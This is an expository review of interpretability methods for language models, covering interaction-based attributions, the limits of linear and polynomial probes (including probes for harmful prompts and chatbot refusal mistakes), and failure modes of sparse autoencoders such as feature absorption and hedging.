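Kang and colleagues judged explanations by their faithfulness, the share of the variation in a model's output that an explanation predicts when words are hidden at random. They tested two fairly small models, DistilBERT on film reviews and Llama 3.2 3B on questions about texts. On long inputs, SPEX was up to 20% more faithful than additive scores. For one question that required combining facts from a 128-sentence text, the top three-way interaction was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

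SPEX was also used to explain a mistake by GPT-4o mini. In a changed version of the trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found that both occurrences, "pulling" and "lever" formed a four-way interaction that pushed the model towards the wrong answer. This interaction is consistent with the model having memorised the original puzzle, which the two separate scores for "trolley" would hardly suggest.

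Tens of thousands of runs for one explanation take too much compute for large models. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number about tenfold at equal faithfulness. They noticed that when several features interact strongly, smaller groups of those features usually do too. In 20 examples from two tasks, over 80% of the subsets formed by removing one feature from a top interaction were also top interactions. ProxySPEX hides words at random, trains boosted decision trees to predict the model's outputs, and extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to preserve the trees' faithfulness.

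Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with LASSO, a regression that gives weights to a limited number of words, on four data sets with inputs of 60 to 512 features. ProxySPEX was about 15–25% more faithful and kept improving with more runs after LASSO had levelled off. Their budgets were 2 to 8 times n × log₂ n runs, where n is the number of features, so a 256-word review took 4,096 to 16,384 runs. SPEX needed more than that. Even at the largest budget, it was better than LASSO at finding influential words only on the film reviews. An interaction method with too few runs can therefore be worse than an additive one.

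There are two reasons for caution about these gains. First, random masks hide about half of the words on average, so faithfulness mostly measures predictions about badly damaged texts rather than the text a user wrote. Second, ProxySPEX relies on small interactions to find larger ones. XOR has a pair term but no individual terms in this expansion, so the trees have nothing to start from. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees do poorly when interactions lack this nested structure. The interactions that additive scores miss completely are therefore among the hardest for ProxySPEX to find.

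The most recent successor is ProxySHAP, introduced by Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. It also trains trees on masked outputs, but computes the interaction scores from them much faster, which makes deeper trees practical. It can then estimate the trees' errors and correct the scores. The correction helps for small inputs but often adds more noise than it removes for large ones, so Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly below 30 features. Across 54 data sets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX, and it worked with more than 1,000 features. These errors are mostly distances from the true interaction scores, so they don't measure how much better the explanations are than additive ones. Many of the models in the benchmark were boosted trees, which favours a method built on trees, although the advantage held for other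 kinds of models too.

Someone who only wants to find a few important parts of a model may not need to know how they interact. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the attention heads, the parallel units of an attention block, that Llama 3.1 8B needs for mathematics. An additive method with 300 evaluations found heads whose removal reduced performance about as much as removing those ProxySPEX found with 500, and it searched all 1,024 heads while ProxySPEX searched 96. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because ProxySPEX had only a tenth of its usual budget.

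### Whether people can use the fuller explanations

A more faithful explanation is only useful if people can understand it. Kang and colleagues concede that interactions can be slow to work through by hand, and Butler and colleagues concede that interactions are harder to read than single scores. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) criticises both methods for a "persistent semantic gap". SPEX outputs combinations, but the human annotations used to check it were flat lists. A match therefore shows that SPEX found the right pieces of text, but not that people think about them in those combinations.

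The most direct evidence comes from a user study in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2023). Explanations that explicitly included interactions, such as decision trees, tended to describe the models more accurately than additive ones, but machine learning practitioners were better able to use the additive explanations for various tasks. If even specialists have this difficulty, a long list of interactions seems unlikely to help most other people. The result may not apply to every format, because following a chain of conditions in a decision tree is quite different from reading a short list of pair scores.

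Additive explanations can also be easy to use because they hide complications. An earlier version of that work, *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018), trained additive models to imitate neural networks and plotted one curve per feature. Adding the term x₁·x₂ to the function behind the data, with both inputs spread evenly around zero, didn't change the curve for x₂. Adding the term |x₃| raised to the power 2|x₄| put a peak in the curve for x₄, because the term's average over x₃ is 1/(2|x₄| + 1). A reader would mistake this peak for an effect of x₄ alone. Including the interactions raised the additive imitation's typical error from about 0.08 to 0.35.

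In *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for end users, a few participants noticed on their own that plots of one feature at a time ignore interactions, and complained about it. Many participants used the same plots to work out how to change a prediction in their favour. Missing interactions would be a problem for this use, since the benefit of changing one feature may depend on the others.

### Grouping features that interact

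A compromise is to keep a short additive explanation but let some of its parts be groups. The Shapley Sets of Sivill and Flach and the step-by-step method of Gosiewska and Biecek both do this. Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, proposed a version called iSHAP, which puts every feature into exactly one group. It looks for the grouping that minimises

(prediction − sum of v over the groups)² + λ × (number of pairs that share a group)

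The first part penalises separating features that interact. The second penalises large groups, because a single group containing every feature would predict perfectly without explaining anything. The user sets λ to balance the two penalties.

There are too many possible groupings to try, so iSHAP first tests whether each pair of inputs has a nonzero average interaction. It links the two inputs in each pair that passes and considers only groups whose members are connected by links. The final scores are Shapley values with the groups as players, so they still add up to the prediction.

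Xu and colleagues show this with a bike rental prediction that uses ten features. SHAP lists winter and humidity as good for rentals and a medium temperature as bad, which is puzzling. The complete set of n-Shapley values has 751 non-zero scores. iSHAP finds two groups of features that explain the high prediction. The first is that the day is dry and warm for winter, and the second is that it is a Saturday with little wind.

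For XOR at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), the penalty is (0 − 2)² = 4 for keeping the features separate and λ for grouping them, so they are grouped if λ is below 4. The group's score is 0 because the output is the same as at the baseline, so the score alone would again make the features look irrelevant. Xu and colleagues therefore also report the difference between a group's joint contribution and the sum of its members' separate contributions, which here is −2.

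The pair test can miss interactions that cancel on average, as they do in a majority vote of three. When all three vote yes and the baseline is three no votes, iSHAP would find no links between the voters if it gave equal weight to a yes and a no from the third voter. It would then leave all three separate, although none of them can change the baseline result alone. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the test may wrongly rule out such pairs, but report that it keeps most true interactions and helps to avoid spurious ones.

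## What a linear probe can and cannot read

Scores for inputs can show that two words act together, but they don't show what the model has worked out from those words. For that, researchers look at the activations. Their simplest tool is the linear probe. Given the activations h₁ to h_d, it computes

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d·h_d + c

and answers yes if the score is above zero.

To train a probe, researchers collect texts with known labels, such as true and false statements. They run the model on each text and save the activations at one layer and position. Without changing the model, they then fit the weights w and the constant c that best predict the labels, usually by logistic regression. They test the probe on texts held back from training. Many studies measure its performance by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one.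 AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

A linear probe's score is additive, and only the threshold applied to it is nonlinear. If two features have separate directions in the activations, each moves the score by a fixed amount regardless of the other's value.

### AND, XOR and the missing product

Suppose the activations hold two features, A and B, each 0 or 1 and each in its own direction. A linear probe can then compute any score of the form pA + qB + c. The score A + B − 1.5 is above zero only when both features are on, so the probe can read AND. AND contains an interaction, but its best additive estimate is still highest when both features are on. The best additive estimate of XOR is the same for all four combinations, so the probe cannot separate the cases where XOR is 1 from those where it is 0.

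No choice of weights p and q and bias c lets a linear probe read XOR. The score must be positive when only A or only B is on, so p + c > 0 and q + c > 0, which add up to p + q + 2c > 0. It must be negative when neither or both are on, so c < 0 and p + q + c < 0, which add up to p + q + 2c < 0 and contradict the first result. Of the 16 possible yes/no functions of two features, XOR and its opposite are the only ones this probe can't read.

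A probe can read XOR if it also has access to the product AB, because A + B − 2AB is 1 when exactly one feature is on and 0 otherwise. Lee and Kondor (2026) demonstrated this in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* with two values, each +1 or −1, spread over 64 activations by a random linear mapping and a shift. A linear probe for whether the two values were equal got 50.1% right, which is chance, while a probe given all products of two activations got 100%.

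Lee and Kondor also tested two small language models from the Pythia family on sentences that declare A, B and C true or false. Linear probes read each of the three truth values perfectly. They then tried to compute logical combinations of these values from the three probe scores. A weighted sum was enough for AND and for a majority vote, but XOR of two values needed products of two scores, and XOR of all three needed products of three. Because they used only the probe scores, the results show what it takes to compute XOR from the separate values, but not whether the model had already stored the XOR elsewhere in its activations.

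A linear probe is only guaranteed to be able to read the AND of two features if each feature takes just two values, such as 0 and 1. Suppose instead that each feature varies evenly between 0 and 1 and counts as on above 0.5. The cases where both are on fill the upper-right quarter of a square, and no straight line can separate that quarter from the rest.

### The Othello stones

The model trained on Othello moves shows how a missing product can mislead researchers. In 2022, Kenneth Li and co-workers, who trained the model, tried to read the board from its activations. Linear probes for black and white stones did poorly, while probes with a hidden layer did much better. The model seemed to represent the board nonlinearly.

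Linear probes succeeded in 2023, when Neel Nanda and co-workers asked for each stone's owner (the player to move or the opponent) instead of its colour. Write +1 for a black stone and −1 for a white one, +1 for a stone of the current player and −1 for an opponent's, and +1 or −1 for Black or White to move. Then

colour = owner × turn

The model had a direction for the owner of each stone, but a linear probe can't multiply owner by turn to get the colour.

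The choice of training data could have hidden the problem. In positions with Black to move, labelling stones by colour is the same as labelling them by owner. A probe trained only on those positions would appear to read colour almost perfectly, but would get nearly every stone wrong with White to move.

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* reports that the separate linear probes for the squares of the board can all be computed from the same parts: one set of vectors for squares, another for colours, and a matrix that binds a square to a colour. Someone who had only the probes, even successful ones, would see their directions as unrelated and miss how the model composes them.

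### XORs that models store anyway

If a model has computed A XOR B and given the result its own direction, a linear probe can read it like any other feature. A researcher found that LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from Meta, does this for arbitrary pairs of features, even though most XORs have no obvious use. The researcher had thought the idea absurd and set out to refute it.

The texts were statements about the locations of cities, plain and negated. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". Linear probes on the activations at the final full stop could read which name the text began with and whether the statement was negated, and they could read the XOR of the two almost perfectly. Subtracting their respective average activations from the plain and negated statements made negation unreadable, but the XOR remained readable. Other pairs of features gave similar results. The effect was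 weaker in a test on a different model, where probes read the name and a product review's sentiment with over 90% accuracy but their XOR with at most 75%.

A probe can find XOR even if the model never computes it, because any stored quantity that depends on A and B jointly is enough. On the four combinations of A and B, such a quantity equals a constant plus pA + qB + i·AB, where i is its interaction. If i isn't zero, the probe can subtract the separate effects of A and B to get the product, then use it to build XOR. This leaves open why models store so many joint quantities.

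If a model has features for the first name Michael and the last name Jordan, storing their AND as well is plainly useful. The AND of "Alice" and "not" is less useful to store, but many useful features may correlate slightly with that combination, and a probe could add up these weak signals to detect it.

Another possibility is interference. If the same attention heads carry both features, the vector for A may come out slightly different when B is present. The activations are then

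A·u + B·v + AB·e

where u and v are the directions of the two features and e is the small shift. A probe can read the product from e even though the model never meant anything by it.

A third idea is that early layers compute many combinations because their computation can't depend on which ones later layers will use. The researcher rejected a fourth explanation, that any large network mixes its inputs enough to make XORs readable, after repeating the experiment on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. The other explanations remain open, and more than one may be right.

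The finding means that probes can fail in a new way. Suppose we train a probe for A only on texts where B is off. A and A XOR B are identical on those texts, so the probe will use both directions. When B is on, A XOR B is the opposite of A, so the XOR direction pushes the probe's score the wrong way.

The severity of this problem depends on how strongly the model stores the XOR. Suppose A and the XOR are each coded as +1 or −1 and stored along orthogonal directions, with strengths s and t. A probe that uses the difference between the two classes' average activations gives scores of size s² + t² in training and s² − t² once B is on. If the strengths are equal, the scores with B on are all zero and the probe does no better than chance. If the XOR is half as strong as A, 60% of the margin remains.

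Ordinary checks for spurious correlations would not catch this, because B never varied in the training data. To prevent it, the training texts would have to vary in every feature the model stores, and nobody can list all of those features.

In practice, probes often work on new data. In the LLaMA experiment, a probe for truth trained only on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's, although transfer from plain to negated statements was worse. XORs also seem to be much weaker than the features they combine. Negation lay along the first principal component of the activations and the name along the third, while their XOR became visible only from the sixth onwards. So the problem is probably smaller than the worst case suggests, but a probe trained on narrow data can still contain a component that reverses on other data.

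### Probes with product terms

If the model hasn't stored a combination, the probe has to build it, for example with products. Lee and Kondor give a mathematical reason to prefer products over other nonlinear functions. Two models can produce identical outputs while storing the same information in different coordinates. Under standard conditions, two such models' activations just before the output layer differ only by an affine map, which can rotate, stretch, shear and shift them. A type of probe that works in one model should therefore have a counterpart in the other.

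They also require that the probe be simple, meaning a weighted sum of a finite set of continuous functions. They prove that the only families of probes that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree, apart from the trivial family that contains only zero. Degree 1 gives linear probes, degree 2 adds all products of two activations, and so on. A family with only some of these products does not stay the same under a change of coordinates. For example, replacing h₁ with h₁ + h₂ turns h₁h₂ into h₁h₂ + h₂², and the smaller family may not include h₂².

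The theorem doesn't determine which degree to use, and its argument about coordinates covers only the final layer. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that earlier layers may have different symmetries.

Products are expensive. For a model with 512 activations per position, a full degree-2 probe has 131,841 weights and took 44 minutes to train, against 38 seconds for a linear one. With 768 activations, training exceeded the computing budget. A cheaper version multiplies just two weighted sums and adds the result to an ordinary linear probe:

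(u·h + b)(v·h + b′) + w·h + c

If the first sum reads A and the second reads B, this is enough for XOR. Lee and Kondor call it a rank-1 probe.

They tried it on the agreement between subjects and verbs, as in "dogs run" against "dogs runs". A subject and verb agree if both are singular or both are plural, which is the opposite of XOR. Lee and Kondor trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties, applied them to the subject and the verb, and used the resulting 60 scores to predict agreement:

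| Model | Weighted sum (AUROC) | All products | Rank-1 | Gain of rank-1 over weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 | 16.8 points |
| Pythia-160M | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 19.0 points |
| Pythia-410M | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 20.0 points |

The version with all products fitted its training data almost perfectly but did worse on new data, a sign of overfitting. The weighted sum beat guessing, presumably because singular words outnumber plural ones, so a plural subject is more likely to be in a mismatched pair.

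These gains depend on already having good probes for grammatical number. When Lee and Kondor started from the raw activations, adding products raised the AUROC by only 2.6 to 8.7 points, and the best result was 0.723. Products also help little with a property that already has its own direction. On singular versus plural, a full degree-2 probe on Pythia-70M got 91.7% and a linear probe got 91.9%. When three grammatical properties were combined with AND, products of two added 0.2 to 2 points, and products of three added at most another 0.1.

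In a safety experiment in the same paper, Lee and Kondor tested whether probes can detect when a chatbot makes a mistake, either by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. Such a mistake is an XOR of two features, the risk in the prompt and the refusal in the response. They ran Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts, each with a strict and a permissive system prompt. The linear probes for risk and refusal were almost perfect, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.992. A weighted sum of their scores detected mistakes with an AUROC of 0.906, and adding the products raised this to 0.974. The rank-1 version got 0.976.

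0.906 is high for a linear probe on an XOR, probably because the four combinations were far from equally common. For example, if the model rarely refused benign prompts, most mistakes would be harmful prompts that it answered, and a linear probe can read that combination.

With two such good probes, one could also turn each score into a yes/no answer and compare the answers, without further training. For agreement on Pythia-410M, a fixed rule like this scored 80.5%, compared with roughly 70% for the linear methods and 86.3% for a trained combination with products. Building an XOR is therefore easy for someone who has probes for both parts and suspects that their combination matters, but finding out which parts to combine is much harder.

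### How much products help with harmful prompts

A probe can search for useful products itself, so nobody has to choose the parts in advance. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) developed truncated polynomial classifiers for this purpose in *Beyond Linear Probes*. Their classifier starts with a linear probe, then adds a term for products of two activations, one for products of three, and so on up to five. They train one term at a time and freeze the earlier ones. A user can stop after any term, which saves compute because clear cases can use the linear probe alone and only ambiguous ones need the later terms.

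They trained it to recognise harmful prompts, using nearly 87,000 labelled examples for training and validation. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts that a probe flags with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. The table also includes a small neural network with about as many weights for comparison.

| Model | Linear probe | Polynomial, degree 5 | Small neural network |
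|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.86 | 88.49 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 85.57 | 85.48 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 88.05 | 87.86 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 84.48 | 83.77 |

The polynomial probe scored between 0.04 and 1.35 points higher than the linear probe. These gains are small given that, on Gemma, the polynomial has about 1.4 million weights and the linear probe has 5,377. For most harmful prompts, a single direction seems to work nearly as well as the polynomial.

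Some categories showed larger differences than the average. On Gemma, the polynomial was almost 10 percentage points more accurate for prompts about private information and for prompts about stereotypes and discrimination. It makes sense that these categories would depend on combinations, since a name and a request for an address can each be harmless on its own. But these are the best categories for one layer of one model, and the test set has only about 1,700 prompts in total, so the exact figure is uncertain.

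The difference was also larger on some data from other sources. On ToxicChat, a collection of real requests to a chatbot, the F1 score rose from 46.3 to 57.7, and the share of harmless prompts that the probe flagged fell from 12.5% to 8.0%. On a set from OpenAI, the F1 score rose from 66.3 to 69.0. So the extra terms did more than fit the training set. Oldfield and colleagues didn't test small training sets, where they expect overfitting to be a bigger problem.

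In principle, the classifier can also show which pairs of activations led to a decision. For a request for instructions to build a nuclear bomb, the linear and pairwise terms together gave a score of 18.11, and the largest contributions from single pairs were about 0.005. With 5,376 activations there are more than 14 million pairs, so the explanation is exact but too long for anyone to read. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest applying the method to more interpretable features.

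### Linear storage without linear readability

In the cases so far, a linear probe could read each feature separately and failed only on combinations. It can also fail on a single feature that the model stores in its own direction when many features share few dimensions.

A linear probe can fail to read a feature even when the activations are simply a sum of features times directions. Suppose three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) in two dimensions, and at most one of them is on at a time. The activation is then either one of those three points or (0, 0). These four points are all different, so a lookup table could identify the active feature. But (0.4, 0.4) lies inside the triangle formed by the other three points, and no straight line can separate a point inside a triangle from all three corners, so a linear probe can't read the third feature.

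Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call the two properties linear representation and linear accessibility. They asked how many dimensions d a model needs for m features if at most k are active at once:

| How the features are read | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| By any method | on the order of k·log(m/k) are enough |
| By linear probes | at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k), and k²·log m are enough |

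The k² comes from interference, since a probe for one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature. With k features active, each may contribute only about 1/k of the permitted error. Random directions in d dimensions overlap by roughly 1/√d, so keeping the overlap below 1/k takes about k² dimensions, ignoring the logarithm. Adding a constant and an activation function to the probe doesn't change the result much.

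Linear reading still leaves room for far more features than dimensions, because the number of dimensions needed, d, grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, m. It works less well when many features are active at once. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million concepts with 100 active at once. The formulas give about 920 dimensions for nonlinear reading and 20,000 for linear reading, while a typical language model has 4,096. Both estimates are rough because they set the formulas' unknown constants to 1. The bound also requires every feature to be readable in every permitted combination, so a model with 4,096 dimensions could still have many features that a linear probe reads well on ordinary text.

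Garg and colleagues also show that the best direction for reading a feature may differ from the direction in which the model stores it. A probe for "cat" shouldn't respond to the stored direction of "happy", so it may have to tilt away from the stored direction of "cat". The weights of a successful probe therefore don't necessarily show what the model adds to its activations when the feature is present.

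Nonlinear methods can recover more by assuming that few features are active. In the example with three features, the point (0.4, 0.4) could mean that the third feature is on, or that the first two are both on at a strength of 0.4. Sparse coding selects the explanation with fewer active features, which is correct here. It requires the list of directions and must solve this problem separately for each input.

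Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested linear probes and sparse coding on new combinations of familiar concepts. In their simplest illustration, concepts 1 and 2 appear together in the training data, as do concepts 2 and 3, but concepts 1 and 3 appear together only in the test data. Linear probes that were perfect on the training combinations failed on new ones. Sparse coding, given the true directions, recovered the concepts almost perfectly at every size tested.

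Correlations between concepts in the training data, as well as crowding, may explain the probes' failure. In the three-concept illustration, concept 1 is on in training exactly when concept 3 is off, so a probe for concept 1 can partly learn "not 3". It would then do worse on the new combination even if every concept had its own dimension. Crowding adds to the problem by distorting the boundary the probe needs.

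Outside such experiments, nobody knows the true directions. Sparse autoencoders are trained to estimate them, but Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that the learned directions were often substantially wrong. Among the methods that find features without labelled data, only sparse coding with learned directions beat a probe on the raw activations of Pythia-70M. So a more powerful way of reading features can help with real models too, but only if the directions are good enough.

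### When a stronger probe does not help

A linear probe may perform poorly because the texts lack the information it is meant to read, so poor performance is not good evidence that the model stores that information nonlinearly. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) studies probes for demographic attributes such as gender. Researchers usually test these probes on pairs like "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", where the pronoun marks gender and the AUROC is close to 1. Most sentences in ordinary text contain no such marker.

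Suppose that a share α of the texts has a marker and that the probe reads every marker correctly. It will then rank a positive and a negative example correctly if at least one of them has a marker, and guess if neither does. The AUROC is

1 − (1 − α)²/2

which is about 0.75 when 30% of the texts have a marker and 0.60 when 10% do. This limit applies to nonlinear probes as well, because no probe can find information that isn't there. Hai and Li confirmed this with nonlinear probes. They also describe a case where only linear probes suffer, when the two groups lie on a curved surface and the straight-line distance between them is much shorter than the distance along the surface.

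Small samples add to the problem. By their formula, an audit of 100 texts has an 80% chance of detecting markers only if at least about 6% of the texts contain them. This assumes the weakest separation they measured and a 5% false alarm rate. If fewer texts contain markers, a result near 0.5 means the audit was too small to show whether the model is biased.

*POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) tested probes for 17 concepts on three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For five difficult concepts, including hedging, causation and contrast, linear probes performed close to chance. Replacing them with small neural networks lowered the AUROC by 0.008 to 0.18, because the networks overfitted the 1,400 training passages.

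However, the paper contradicts itself on two of these concepts, legal formality and the density of negations, because it also lists them among those for which the neural network beat the linear probe by at least 0.03. The evidence is more consistent for hedging, causation and contrast. Even there, the problem may come from averaging activations over passages of 300 to 500 tokens, which can obscure a signal carried by a few words. Agarwal found that how tokens were combined made a difference of 0.04 to 0.11 on concepts of medium difficulty.

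### When the probe does the computing

A stronger probe may succeed by computing the answer itself. Activations contain a lot of information about the text, and a sufficiently powerful classifier could compute almost anything from them. Its success would then show that the activations contained the necessary information, but not that the model had combined it.

In the agreement experiment, Lee and Kondor paired each subject with a verb from a different sentence to rule out other clues. The model never processed the two words together, so it can't have computed whether they agreed. The rank-1 probe still reached an AUROC of 0.955 by multiplying two features that the model had stored separately, so the result isn't evidence that the model represents agreement.

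A company that wants to block harmful prompts can use any probe that works, whether the model or the probe combines the features. Someone who wants to know what the model itself has computed needs a simpler probe, or a test that changes the activations and observes the output.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking a probe by assigning arbitrary labels to words and training the same kind of probe to predict them. If it does almost as well on the arbitrary labels as on the real property, much of its success comes from its own capacity to learn. Another check is to train a classifier on the text alone, without the model. Lee and Kondor trained one that only weighs the words and word pairs in a text. It reached an AUROC of 0.981 at recognising jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, while their linear probe on Qwen's activations reached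 0.974. On test texts where both classes used similar vocabulary, the word-based classifier fell to 0.828. For the sentiment of film reviews, it scored only 0.834 even on the ordinary test, against 0.975 for the probe, so there the activations clearly contributed something that individual words and word pairs did not.

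## How sparse dictionaries rebuild activations by addition

Sparse autoencoders need no labels, unlike linear probes, which can only find a property that someone has thought of and labelled. They are small networks that researchers train on a language model's activations to find a large dictionary of directions, a few of which add up to the activations at any given position. Each direction is called a dictionary feature, and people name it by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

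An autoencoder processes a vector of activations x in three steps:

1. The encoder computes a score for each dictionary feature, as a linear probe does.
2. A sparsity rule sets most scores to zero. Some autoencoders remove only the negative scores, others remove everything below a learned threshold, and "TopK" autoencoders keep a fixed number of the highest scores. What remains are the strengths z₁, z₂ and so on.
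3. The decoder multiplies each strength by its feature's direction and adds up the results:

x̂ = d₀ + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here d₀ is a constant vector and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

(squared distance between x and x̂) + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first part of the training loss is the reconstruction error. The second part, which TopK autoencoders can omit, penalises using many features or large strengths. A dictionary usually has far more features than the model has activations at one position. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) used 16,384 features for the 768 activations of GPT-2 Small, with 64 active at a time.

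### No term for a combination

In the decoder's sum, each dictionary feature contributes its strength times its direction, whatever else is active. This limits how the dictionary can describe a combination of features. Their effects on the model's behaviour may still not add up, as *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) points out, because later layers can make those effects depend on one another.

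Koromilas and colleagues use "Starbucks" as an example. Suppose the activations are s for a text about stars, c for a text about coffee, and s + c + b for a text about Starbucks, where b is an extra direction for the brand. Then b is the four-run interaction between the two features. A dictionary with only "star" and "coffee" features would return s + c for Starbucks, the same as for a text about drinking coffee under the stars.

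To rebuild b, the dictionary needs a third feature. The encoder can provide one, since a weighted sum and a threshold are enough to compute the AND of "star" and "coffee". But the decoder adds this "Starbucks" feature like any other, with nothing to connect it to those two. The sparsity penalty also favours giving "Starbucks" the whole direction s + c + b and switching the other two features off, because one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than three.

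The penalty can produce compound features even when there is no interaction. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, mention a problem Till described, where an autoencoder learns a "red triangle" feature in addition to "red" and "triangle". Suppose the "red" and "triangle" directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and a red triangle is their sum. Using both features incurs a penalty of 2, while using a single feature pointing halfway between them incurs a penalty of only √2, or about 1.41. A compound feature in the dictionary is therefore not evidence that the model treats the combination as anything more than the sum of its parts.

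### Absorption and hedging

Autoencoders work best when the underlying features are statistically independent. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, built activations from four independently active features with perpendicular directions, and an autoencoder recovered all four. When they made one feature occur only with another, the autoencoder no longer separated the two.

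They call this failure feature absorption. Take the features "starts with S" and "short". Every occurrence of the word "short" starts with S, so the second feature never occurs without the first. With the rates from their toy model, "starts with S" is on 25% of the time and "short" 5% of the time. An autoencoder can rebuild both perfectly in two ways:

| Word | Share of cases | Strengths with separate features | Strengths with absorption |
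|---|---|---|---|
| Another word with S | 20% | S: 1, short: 0 | S: 1, short: 0 |
| "short" | 5% | S: 1, short: 1 | S: 0, short: 1 |
| Average total strength | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

In the last column, the direction for "short" also contains the direction for "starts with S", so the S feature can stay off. The reconstruction is still perfect and the penalty is lower, so training favours absorption. If all directions must have length 1, as in many autoencoders, the penalty still falls, but only to about 0.27.

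The two original features combine purely by addition, but the autoencoder introduces an interaction between them. The dictionary feature that people would label "starts with S" is active only for words that start with S and are not "short".

The same thing happens in real models. In a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, the absorption study found a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S but stayed off for "short". The feature for "short" was on instead, and ablating it strongly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from that feature's direction, ablating the feature had little effect. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other people had published. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries.

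Absorption can occur even when the rarer feature sometimes appears without the common one. In a toy version where this happened in 5% of the rarer feature's cases, the dictionary feature for the common one dropped from a strength of 1 to 0.67 when both were on.

A narrower dictionary has a different problem, which *Feature Hedging* describes. Suppose the dictionary has room for only one feature, and "starts with S" and "short" occur as often as before. The best choice for interpretation would be the direction for "starts with S", which leaves an average squared error of 0.05. But the error is smaller if the direction tilts towards "short". If the encoder and decoder share one direction of length 1, tilting it by an angle θ gives an error of

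0.20 × sin²θ + 0.05 × (1 − sin 2θ)

This is lowest at about 13°, where the error is 0.038. The resulting direction contains about a quarter as much of "short" as of "starts with S", which matches what Chanin and colleagues found when they trained such an autoencoder.

Hedging requires only that the features be correlated. If the correlation is negative, the direction contains a negative amount of the missing feature. In dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with 128 to 65,536 features, hedging declined with width but never reached zero. Choosing a width is hard because widening a dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption.

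Matryoshka autoencoders are meant to avoid absorption by training nested dictionaries, each of which must rebuild the activations on its own. This forces the smallest dictionary to learn general features, but it also makes hedging worse because that dictionary is narrow. *Feature Hedging* proposes giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in training. That improved several benchmark scores, but a single choice of weights can't always cancel both absorption and hedging for every feature.

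### Circles become lists

A dictionary can also split one feature into many. Engels and colleagues found circular features that they call irreducible, meaning that no rotation or shift turns them into two parts that are either statistically independent or never occur together. Under this definition, latitude and longitude could be separate features, and so could dog breeds. The two coordinates of a point on a circle don't qualify, because each restricts the other and both are usually nonzero.

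If the days of the week lie on a circle, two directions are enough to describe them, but an autoencoder that used those two would need both for almost every point. With seven directions, one for each day, it needs only one active feature at a time. The sparsity penalty therefore favours seven separate day features, and someone who reads the dictionary one feature at a time would miss that the days form a circle.

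Engels and colleagues recovered circles by grouping dictionary features with similar directions. For each group, they rebuilt the activations from that group's features alone and examined the resulting shape. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the circles for weekdays, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on a combined measure of irreducibility.

They could also change Mistral 7B's answers to questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" by moving its activations within the weekday plane they had recovered this way. On average, this put the logit of the intended answer 2.01 above that of the original answer, compared with 2.58 when they used a probe trained specifically to find the circle. So the dictionary had preserved the plane, but they needed further analysis to find it.

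Few of the other groups were easy to interpret. Engels and colleagues don't know whether this is because such features are rare, because they have more than two dimensions or because the grouping missed them.

### What an adjective switches off

If dictionary features described the parts of a text separately, adding a compatible detail should add features without removing any. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so "yellow shovel" should keep the features for "shovel" and gain some for "yellow". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this prediction in *Beyond a Bag of Features*.

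They made artificial activations from 10 to 100 known directions in 50 dimensions. Each direction was active 20% of the time, independently of the others. After training autoencoders on these sums, they compared the dictionary features for a pair of directions with the features for each direction alone. The pair's features mostly matched the union of the two separate sets, with agreement scores typically between 0.8 and 1. The result held in 1,000 dimensions with up to 5,000 directions, provided the dictionary was wide enough.

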